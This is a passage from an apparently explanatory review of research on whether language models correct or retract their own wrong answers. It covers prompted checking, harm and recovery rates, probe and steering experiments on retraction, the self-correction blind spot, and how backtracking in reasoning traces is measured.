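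Tyen and colleagues noticed the same effect in their object-tracking task, where the correction procedure fixed 43.9 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 percent of right ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy would rise to 68.6 percent, while one that starts at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent. The 6.7 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from three spoiled answers out of 45. Still, the calculation helps explain why GPT-4 became less accurate at arithmetic when Huang and colleagues had it check its work. It had initially answered 191 of their 200 sample problems correctly, so it had only nine wrong answers to fix.

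The identity allows r and h to change as models improve. A better model might change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. It might also have more trouble correcting its remaining errors, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence that it does. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked each to check the answers it had got wrong.

| Model | First answers right | Errors repaired | Recovery rate (95% interval) |
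|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% (20–34) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% (22–37) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% (6–35) |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox, because the model with the best first answers repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's, and the rest came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. A model can fix a calculation error by redoing the calculation, but if it has misread the problem, it will probably misread it again.

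The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek's rate is based on five repaired answers, and its interval overlaps both of the others. The models also classified their own errors, and Li's results give little reason to trust those classifications. Li tested only wrong answers, so the results don't show how often checking would spoil right ones or whether it would have raised any model's overall accuracy. DeepSeek would have lost accuracy overall if checking had spoiled six of its 470 right answers, while GPT-3.5 could have spoiled 44 of its 332 and still gained.

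### Gains and losses across 29 models

Zhang reports the harm rates that Li left out, and for many more models. The study covers 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three tests: GSM8K; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. After revision, accuracy fell for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 tested on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 tested on Corr2Cause.

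These counts make the BoolQ results look worse than they were, because 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one percentage point. A few were very large. Devstral 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, fell from 91 to 30 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so uncertainty alone would not explain the drop. Either the model systematically reversed its answers or the scoring software could not read many of them, since Zhang counts an unreadable answer as wrong.

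For some combinations, Zhang reports how many answers changed in each direction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, took the 1,319 problems of GSM8K with these results:

- 186 answers were right both times.
- 44 were right and became wrong.
- 381 were wrong and became right.
- 708 were wrong both times.

Accuracy rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, but the second pass changed 19.1 percent of the initially correct answers to wrong ones. The table compares this result with three other cases. The break-even values are calculated from Zhang's counts as r / (r + h).

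| Model and test | Starting accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Checking still lowered the larger model's accuracy, while it raised the accuracy of the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25 points. This happened because the larger model started just above its break-even point, the accuracy at which corrections and new errors cancel out, and the smaller one started far below its own. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at 90 percent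 and changed answers at the same rates, checking would have lowered its accuracy by almost 14 points.

Llama's starting accuracy of 17.4 percent on GSM8K is also suspiciously low. GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 75.9 percent on the same test in Huang and colleagues' study. Several other capable models in Zhang's study started below 25 percent, so the procedure for getting a first answer may have held them back. If so, part of Llama's gain came from a second try at a badly posed task.

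Zhang shows that a procedure's rules can also hide what a model does. Olmo-3-7B got exactly 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, under a procedure that kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked to change it in the required format. In 432 cases the model gave no usable verdict and the software kept the old answer by default, so the unchanged score does not show that the model stood by its answers.

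The wording of the instruction also affects the results. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same first answers. The neutral one told them to double-check and to keep the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed more strongly towards keeping the answer, and two towards changing it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forceful instructions to change the answer led models to correct more wrong answers, but they added even more changes from right to wrong.

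One remedy is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained simple classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but the classifier skipped the useful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56.1.

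Zhang acknowledges that individual answers were available to confirm only two of the 82 combinations. The counts of changed answers come from different summaries than the main accuracy figures, and Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because it is unclear whether all the classifiers were tested on properly separate questions. One leftover chart shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from about 35 to 8 percent on GSM8K, while the main results show it rising from 35.5 to 36.1 percent. Zhang could not establish how the two runs were related. The study's broad pattern of mixed gains and losses is therefore more trustworthy than any single result. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models.

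### Answers that are easy to verify

Kamoi and colleagues had predicted that revision would work where checking is easy, and Stav and colleagues found an example. They gave five models Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each problem is a formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", and the solver must choose true or false for each letter so that every bracket is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the brackets once.

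| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH multiple choice, first answer | BBEH multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Gemini 3 Pro improved even from 97 percent because it changed no correct answers to wrong ones, and checking cannot lower accuracy when the harm rate is zero. Gains were smaller and less consistent on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two models lost a little accuracy on its multiple-choice questions, though all five gained on the questions without options.

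To see why gains differed across BBEH tasks, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 of them for how easily a solver could verify an answer and how much reasoning each required. Average gains rose with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models lost 4.3 points when they reconsidered film recommendations, which scored low on both. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came from logic puzzles that the raters had not considered especially easy to verify, so ease of verification is only part of the explanation.

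Small gains in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11 to 13.5 percent, a gain that was not statistically significant. The published breakdown implies that the model overturned 77 percent of its right answers and repaired 12 percent of its wrong ones. These rates are close to what we would expect if it ignored its first answer and guessed again. If a fresh guess is right with probability a regardless of the first answer, then the repair rate r is a, the rate of overturning right answers h is 1 − a, and the expected change in accuracy is (1 − a)a − a(1 − a) = 0.

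Haiku changed its first choices just as readily in Codenames, where a one-word clue has to lead a partner to certain words. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 after it changed nearly all of its clues. In Hangman, however, it changed only 2 percent of its guesses. Frequent changes did not always lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 percent of its Codenames clues and scored higher. Many clues can be reasonable in Codenames, so a model that looks for a better one will nearly always find an alternative, whether or not it is better.

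### Why the results disagree

Optimists and sceptics often tested different things. Huang and colleagues reused reasoning tests on which others had reported gains with an answer key. Stav and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where a model's poor judgement of its own work might matter less. Their success with SAT does not contradict GPT-4's losses in arithmetic. Neither result is much evidence of how well a model can check a legal summary or a medical explanation, because nobody can check those bracket by bracket, as they can a SAT formula.

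They also began from different first answers. Stav and colleagues took care to keep new facts about the task out of their revision prompts. For the BBEH questions without options, however, they first described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and told it to reply with the exact word or number. In the second pass, the model wrote a critique and then worked through the question again, so some of the gain may come from extra room to reason. This objection applies less to the SAT results, because the first prompt there also included an instruction to analyse the formula.

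A fair test of self-checking would compare it with another method given the same amount of computing. A common choice is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times from scratch and takes a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with a debate in which copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's answers. With nine responses for each method, debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 88.2 percent. Stav and colleagues left this comparison for future work, so their results show that a second look can improve on a first answer, but not whether another method would make better use of the extra computing.

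The models also differed. Most of the discouraging early results come from 2023 models. Newer reasoning models check their work extensively before answering, which leaves fewer errors for a later check to find. In Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. On review, it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones. A model may also be too weak at a task to benefit from checking. Mistral Large scored close to zero at the word game Wordle, and reviewing its answers did not help.

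### What the instruction to check may give away

If a script asks a model to recheck every answer, the request is not evidence of a mistake, but the model may treat it as evidence. The model learned from text written largely by people, who probably ask for a recheck more often when they suspect an error. If it takes the script's request as a sign of error too, it has a reason to change its answer before checking it.

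The effect could be large. A model might give its answer a 90 percent chance of being right, which is odds of nine to one. If wrong answers in its training text were three times as likely as right ones to be followed by a request to recheck, a model that took this into account would lower the odds to three to one, or 75 percent, when asked to recheck, without having found any error.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which presumes that there are some. The model had correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, would spend $75 in 30 days, but after this prompt it said it had made a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest more generally that a checking prompt adds something irrelevant to the input and can lead the model away from its best answer. This may be why GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA, where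 the wrong options are often plausible enough for a model to switch to them when told to think again.

More neutral wording reduces the damage but does not always remove it. Llama 2 started at 62 percent accuracy on GSM8K. One round of checking lowered this to 46.5 percent when the prompt told the model to determine whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems, but only to 58 percent when the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain. With a third prompt, which stated that the answer could be either correct or incorrect, accuracy fell to 43.5 percent.

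Models asked to check their answers usually change right and wrong ones at different rates. On BoolQ, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right, Llama-3.1-70B changed 35 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones. Its changes were therefore related to where the errors were, but the model may not have identified any of them. Models tend to be less sure of the answers they get wrong, and an instruction to check changes an unsure answer more easily than a firm one, which could produce the same pattern.

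Li's results illustrate the gap between noticing an error and changing an answer. When Li asked Claude 3 Haiku whether its wrong solutions were correct, it labelled only 15 of 148 as wrong. Asked to check and correct them, it corrected 43. At least 28 of those corrections were therefore to solutions it had not labelled wrong in the separate test, and they are more simply explained by the model solving the problem again than by its finding an error. GPT-3.5 labelled 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong, but this may not mean it is better at noticing errors, because Li showed it no correct solutions and a model that labelled everything wrong would have scored 100 percent.

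A hint can also help a model find a real mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers had a "blind spot" for errors in their own output, although they could correct errors presented as coming from outside. Words such as "But" and "However" prompted some of the missing corrections, although these words don't indicate what is wrong. An instruction to check may likewise start a search the model could already carry out. To distinguish a real search from a change of answer prompted by the instruction alone, an experimenter would need to check whether the model identifies the actual error, not only whether its final answer changes.

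The revised answers in these experiments are also poor evidence of retraction in the philosophical sense. For the BBEH questions without options, Stav and colleagues told the models not to apologise or mention that they were correcting a mistake. A model that followed this instruction would replace "five" with "four" without taking "five" back. Researchers who want to know whether a model will admit an error of its own accord have to leave out the instruction to check.

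## Experiments on unprompted retraction and the internal states behind it

Yang and Jia did not instruct the model to check its answers. They let it continue writing after it gave an answer and counted how often it retracted that answer. They wanted to study only errors that the model had enough information to catch. A model that has wrongly learned that Hillary Clinton was born in New York has no basis for retracting her name when asked for a politician born there.

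### A test built from the model's own errors

Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that small models often get wrong. One asks for a person who meets two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. The other gives a little-known parent and asks for the celebrity child, which models find much harder than naming a celebrity's parents. They built each test case in four steps:

1. The model answers the question. Suppose it says "Hillary Clinton".
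2. In separate conversations, the model answers simple questions about that person, such as where she was born.
3. Yang and Jia keep the wrong answer only if these replies contradict it. A model that says Clinton was born in Chicago has the fact that rules her out.
4. They put the original question and the bare answer back into the model's input, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue.

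Yang and Jia added correct answers to see how often the models would withdraw those too. The models had produced few correct answers themselves, so the researchers took extra ones from the answer key.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each continuation took the answer back, and it agreed with a human reader in 77 of 80 cases. Its instructions set a loose standard for retraction. One example, about a football manager born in Sydney, counts "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)" as a retraction. A philosopher would not count it, because the reply mentions a fact that conflicts with the answer but never withdraws the answer.

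### How often models retract

Yang and Jia report two measures:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

The counts below follow from their percentages and sample sizes.

| Model and question type | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two conditions | 155 of 601 | 17 of 601 | 26% | 90% |
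| Llama 3.1 8B, celebrities | 61 of 413 | 18 of 413 | 15% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two conditions | 60 of 536 | 8 of 536 | 11% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, celebrities | 29 of 1,000 | 1 of 142 | 3% | 97% |
| Olmo 2 7B, two conditions | 83 of 630 | 1 of 630 | 13% | 99% |
| Olmo 2 7B, celebrities | 15 of 1,000 | 2 of 209 | 1.5% | 88% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but the answers they did retract were usually wrong. On the celebrity test, 88 percent of the answers Olmo retracted were wrong, but 83 percent of all answers in that test were wrong, so retracting at random would have scored nearly as well.

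Recall varies with the model and the wording of the question. Yang and Jia also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the two-condition questions, and it retracted 53 percent of its wrong answers with 91 percent precision. The 8-billion-parameter Llama retracted 46 percent of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but 6 percent when it ended "Just name one", which encourages the model to give a name and stop.

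### Reading the model's state after an answer

To find out why the models kept answers they could have rejected, Yang and Jia trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. The training data contained no retractions, only 2,400 quiz questions with answers, half of them right and half of them wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo. A language model processes text in layers, and at every token each layer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each layer, the probe learned to weight the numbers in the hidden state just after the answer so that their sum separated right answers from wrong ones.

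Yang and Jia then applied the finished probes to their own test cases and called the result a belief score. They tested how well this score predicted whether an answer was true and whether the model would retract it, using AUROC. For retraction, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model retracts gets a lower score than a randomly chosen one it keeps, and guessing would give 0.5.

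From the middle layers onwards, the score predicted whether a model would retract an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was true. When a model kept a wrong answer, its internal state tended to resemble the state that follows a right one, even though the same model could state a fact contradicting that answer in another conversation. Yang and Jia conclude that the models momentarily "believed" their wrong answers, rather than recognising the errors and staying silent.

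Ordinary uncertainty did not explain the retractions. Yang and Jia tested three measures of it, based on the model's token probabilities and on how much its answers varied across repeated attempts. These measures predicted retraction little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533. The belief probes also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though less well than on the small models.

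### Pushing the state in either direction

A correlation could arise because something else causes both the state and the retraction, so Yang and Jia changed the state directly. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states after right quiz answers and after wrong ones, and took the difference:

v = (average state after right answers) − (average state after wrong answers)

They then added a multiple of v to the model's state to push it towards "correct", or subtracted it to push the state towards "incorrect". They did this only at the last token of the answer, so the change could affect later text only through that token. The table shows the share of answers the models retracted. The figures for right answers are calculated from the published recall and precision.

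| Model and question type | Answers | No steering | Towards "incorrect" | Towards "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two conditions | Wrong | 26% | 93% | 1% |
| | Right | 3% | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, celebrities | Wrong | 15% | 77% | 3% |
| | Right | 4% | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two conditions | Wrong | 11% | 84% | 1% |
| | Right | 1% | 82% | 0% |
| Olmo 2 7B, two conditions | Wrong | 13% | 76% | 0% |
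| | Right | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract correct answers about as readily as wrong ones, and Llama retracted more of its correct celebrity answers than its wrong ones. Steering therefore controls whether a model retracts an answer but does not help it distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Steering towards "correct" is better evidence about ordinary retractions than steering the opposite way. Strong enough steering might make a model write almost anything, and Yang and Jia used ten wrong answers to choose, by hand, a strength at which the models retracted in natural language. Stronger steering produced odd text such as "Sterling K. Brown Nope". But on the two-condition questions, steering towards "correct" cut Llama's retractions of wrong answers from 155 to 4, so its ordinary retractions seem to depend on this part of its internal state.

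### How the state leads to a retraction

Steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model stops after giving a name. Steering towards "correct" made the model more likely to stop there, while steering towards "incorrect" tended to make it go on and add a birthplace or profession, which then gave it a reason to reject the name. Even without steering, forcing Llama to continue by adding the word "is" after its answer raised recall from 26 to 57 percent on the two-condition questions, but made almost no difference on the celebrity questions.

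The other route is attention, through which a token draws on earlier ones. An attention weight sets how much a later token takes from an earlier one, and a value vector holds what it takes. Yang and Jia copied the weights and the value vectors separately from a steered run into an unsteered one, keeping the added "is" so that the model could not simply stop. On the two-condition questions, copying the weights raised recall only from 57 to 59 percent, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98 percent, as high as full steering. Steering towards "incorrect" did increase Llama's attention to the name, but the change in the information the name carried had a much larger effect.

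Yang and Jia also tried the method on 188 arithmetic problems from GSM8K that Llama had got wrong. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each solution, and they steered at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, Carla's computer restarts partway through a download, and she has to start over. Llama's solution had her download only the remaining 60 percent. When steered towards "incorrect", Llama wrote that she had to begin again and corrected itself.

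This push led to the right final answer in 71 of the 188 cases, or 38 percent. The opposite push did so in 33, or 18 percent, presumably because any disturbance can put the model on another path. Yang and Jia describe the improvement as about 20 percent, which matches the gap in percentage points. The repairs were not self-initiated, since GPT-4.1 had already found the mistakes.

### What fine-tuning changes

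Yang and Jia then fine-tuned the small models on more questions of the same kinds. Each right answer in the training data ended with "is the correct answer" and each wrong one with "is not the correct answer". Llama's recall rose from 26 to 85 percent on the two-condition questions and from 15 to 90 percent on the celebrity questions. On the two-condition questions, its precision fell from 90 to 78 percent, and it rejected 142 of the 601 right answers, up from 17.

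The steering directions from the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one. Steering towards "incorrect" made the fine-tuned model reject almost every answer. The original probes also tracked the truth better after fine-tuning, even without retraining. Yang and Jia take this to mean that fine-tuning made the model's beliefs more accurate rather than just teaching it a phrase.

The probe results support that reading, but the training also changed the task. The fine-tuned model has learned to grade every answer it gives, in a fixed format and on familiar kinds of question. This is quite different from noticing an occasional error in the middle of ordinary conversation.

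### Whether the state is a belief

Critics doubt that probes of this kind detect beliefs at all. Yang and Jia cite Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) among studies in which probes often failed on material unlike their training data. Yang and Jia suggest that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may instead detect whether the model treats a statement as true, which matches the truth on easy examples but not on hard ones.

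*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this idea on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu collected right and wrong answers from each model, asked it whether each one was correct, and focused on cases where it confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A probe that tracks truth should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones, while a probe that tracks the model's verdict should do the opposite. Lu fitted simple probes on mathematics questions, using only the labels "right" and "wrong", and tested them on film questions, then repeated the test with the two subjects swapped. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

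Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a verdict. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they asked the model to check its answers to trivia questions, it endorsed 68 percent of the wrong ones. Its hidden state at the line break just after a wrong answer predicted whether it would later flag the error, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the probabilities it had given to the answer's tokens did not. Both studies suggest that a model forms some assessment of an answer before anyone asks for one, although Kumaran and colleagues did not measure spontaneous retraction, because they asked for a check.

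It is less clear whether that assessment is a belief. Lu notes that it might reflect familiarity, fluency, or a tendency to stand by what the model has written. Like a belief, it carries over between subjects and, in Yang and Jia's experiments, affects what the model writes next. Unlike most human beliefs, it can easily differ from what the model says elsewhere. A person who knows that Clinton was born in Chicago can forget it for a moment, but we would hesitate to say they believe she was born in New York.

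Another of Yang and Jia's results complicates the claim that the models believed their wrong answers. They trained a separate probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it distinguished them with 82 percent accuracy on similar questions. Steering towards "incorrect" only where this probe found an error raised recall to 74 percent at 81 percent precision. Llama's hidden states therefore seem to contain information about which answers are wrong, but this information does not seem to affect whether it retracts them. This interpretation is uncertain because many of the right answers may have come from the answer key, so the probe could partly be detecting answers that Llama would not have chosen.

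The choice of word matters for honesty. Icard and colleagues propose a rule of persistent honesty, under which a speaker has to retract a claim only if they have stopped believing it. If Llama believed the answer "Hillary Clinton" while writing it, keeping the answer was an honest mistake. If part of the model already registered the error, the case is harder to classify.

### Whether an inserted answer is the model's own

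In the final step of Yang and Jia's test, software inserts the answer into the model's turn. This probably matters little for the wrong answers, because the model produced each of them earlier and computes its hidden states from the text in the same way whether it sampled that text or software inserted it. But the right answers come from the answer key, and the model may never have given them, so when it rejects one, it may be rejecting an answer that someone else wrote.

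No user read or relied on the answers in these experiments. The experiments measure what a model tends to write after a wrong answer, but a real retraction would also have to reach someone who had been given that answer.

### The same error from the model and from a user

In *Self-Correction Bench*, independent researcher Ken Tsui tested whether models treat an error differently depending on who wrote it. He placed the same error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in a user's message, to which the model replied. The simplest set contains errors such as "1 + 1 is 3". A second set contains school arithmetic solutions into which GPT-4.1 had introduced a mistake, and a third contains errors that language models made themselves when solving harder problems.

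Tsui scored whether the model reached the right final answer and defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers equally often in both positions has a blind spot of zero. The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced that average by 89.3 percent. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

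| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School arithmetic | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The models could correct many of these errors, since they did so when a user appeared to have made them. But authorship may not explain the difference. A model can stop after "The answer is 3." in its own turn, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate who made the error from where it falls in the conversation. Yang and Jia's finding about stopping suggests that position accounts for some of the gap, and "Wait" makes it awkward to stop. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct one.

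Tsui also looked for the gap in the hidden states of two small models. He averaged the difference between the states when the error was in the model's turn and when it was in the user's, then shifted the states in the first case towards those in the second. On school arithmetic, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 2 to 26 percent, while a random shift of the same size did nothing. "Wait" barely moved the states in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

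He attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", while in two collections of text from reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Most of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had probably learned to recheck its work rather than learned new arithmetic.

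The 64.5 percent figure was measured on planted errors, so it does not show what share of its own mistakes a chatbot could correct. Tsui also took errors that small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. He treats this as a minimum. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, in which case attributing the errors to a user would not have helped.

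### Tests on stronger models

Tsui found a blind spot of 41 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to an independent replication. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's working, and in some cases repeated it in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and counted only replies that explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

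Repeating the claim under another label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and made no significant difference in the other two. When the claim came from a user, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 53 to 93 percent. In one test, a second copy of the claim inside the model's own working raised the rate by only 7 points, so repetition alone was not responsible for the increase.

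Chen and colleagues tested each combination on about 30 problems, chosen because the model had already let the error pass. The instruction to audit also makes this a test of prompted checking. The most interesting result is that the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. The models often redid the calculation and gave the right answer without mentioning the false step, much as Shannon, in the philosophers' example, stopped standing by her claim about Albert without telling anyone. The new label mainly made the models say the claim was wrong.

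*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot, based on how errors spread through a model's attention steps, and quotes Tsui's figures for the size of the blind spot. The experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues included no models newer than 2025, so they don't show how large the gap is in the frontier models of late 2026.

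The blind spot may be small in models that reason before answering. Tsui found little or no blind spot in most of the reasoning models he tested, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 identified the planted error in all 57 trials. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models from their study because these models retract so often and keep exploring alternatives unnecessarily.

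## Observations of backtracking in the chains of thought of reasoning models

The measured rate of backtracking in reasoning models depends on how researchers define it. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 chains of thought from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, and found backtracking in nearly all of them by their loosest measure. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million chains of thought from several models and found a change of course in 6.31 percent.

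### Ways of counting

The easiest way to find backtracking is to search for words that often signal it. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a paper on needless checking by reasoning models, used the English keywords "Wait" and "But". A search like this would count "But 29 is prime", which retracts nothing, and would miss the retraction in "27 is 3 times 9, so drop it".

A second model can also identify backtracking by reading the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the backtracking steps in 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. The study excluded GPT-5 and other commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The three least accurate models were Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which backtracked least, and QwQ-32B, which backtracked most. The amount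 of backtracking alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked answers rather than wording. They had a model find every possible final answer in a chain of thought, then compared each answer with the next. This shows whether rechecking changed the answer, but it misses any backtracking before the first answer.

The most demanding methods use a rubric for what counts as a real change of course. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro require an explicit cue, such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I stand corrected", followed by a material revision, such as rejecting a hypothesis, switching method or resolving a contradiction. A bare "but" or "however" is not enough. Software looks for the cues, GPT-4o judges the revision, and doubtful cases count as no shift.

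Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, don't require a cue word. They first collect every passage where a model seems to reconsider, including silent changes of answer and failed checks. A passage then has to pass four tests:

- The model already had a hypothesis or interpretation to revise.
- Something identifiable triggered the revision.
- The revision changed a core part of the reasoning, which can be the answer, the evidence or the fit between them.
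- The model tied the change to explicit evidence.

The primes example shows how much the choice matters. The table applies four methods to three passages a model might write.

| Method | "Wait, 27 is 3 times 9, so it's four", after a total of five | "27 is 3 times 9, so drop it", before any total | "Wait, let me recheck. Yes, five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Counted | Missed | Counted |
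| Cue word plus material revision | Counted | Missed | Rejected |
| Four-part test | Counted | Counted | Rejected after the first stage |
| Answer tracking | Counted as a correction | Missed | Counted as a confirmation |

Guo and colleagues' totals show how much a strict rubric can lower the count on the same text. Across 11 models, 19,165 passages passed the first stage, and 6,386 of these passed the four tests. Only 2,413 improved the reasoning and were kept in what the model wrote next.

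Rubrics also leave room for disagreement. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro checked GPT-4o's labels against those of six volunteers, but gave the volunteers narrower instructions: say yes only if the model switched to a different method, and ignore small fixes in arithmetic. If a model wrote "wait" and dropped 27 from a list of primes, that would count under GPT-4o's instructions but probably not under the volunteers'. GPT-4o still matched the volunteers' majority verdict on 18 of 20 examples. The volunteers agreed with one another only about 70 percent of the time.

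A longer text also gives a model more room to change course at least once. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's mathematics prompt set a hard limit of 750 tokens, and GPT-4o was given at most 4,096 characters of reasoning. In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's study, half of Qwen3-8B's attempts at the 2024 competition problems ran to more than 7,300 words.

### Shifts in a million chains of thought

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and tested copies saved at intervals during the training. Each copy made eight attempts at every problem at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The main model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, worked on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them.

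Some shifts were partly prompted. The crossword prompt instructed the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if an answer failed a check. The model still had to detect the failure, but the prompt had already settled that a failed check called for another try.

The main model got 2.57 percent of answers right when it changed course and 16.44 percent right when it didn't. These figures combine three very different tasks, so the more than sixfold difference may be misleading.

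| Task | Attempts | Share with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without | Raw gap in points | Gap adjusted for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.22% | 20.10% | 9.56% | +10.54 | +3.26 |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.65% | 14.35% | 32.70% | −18.35 | −8.31 |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.32% | 0.00% | 0.02% | −0.02 | −0.03 |

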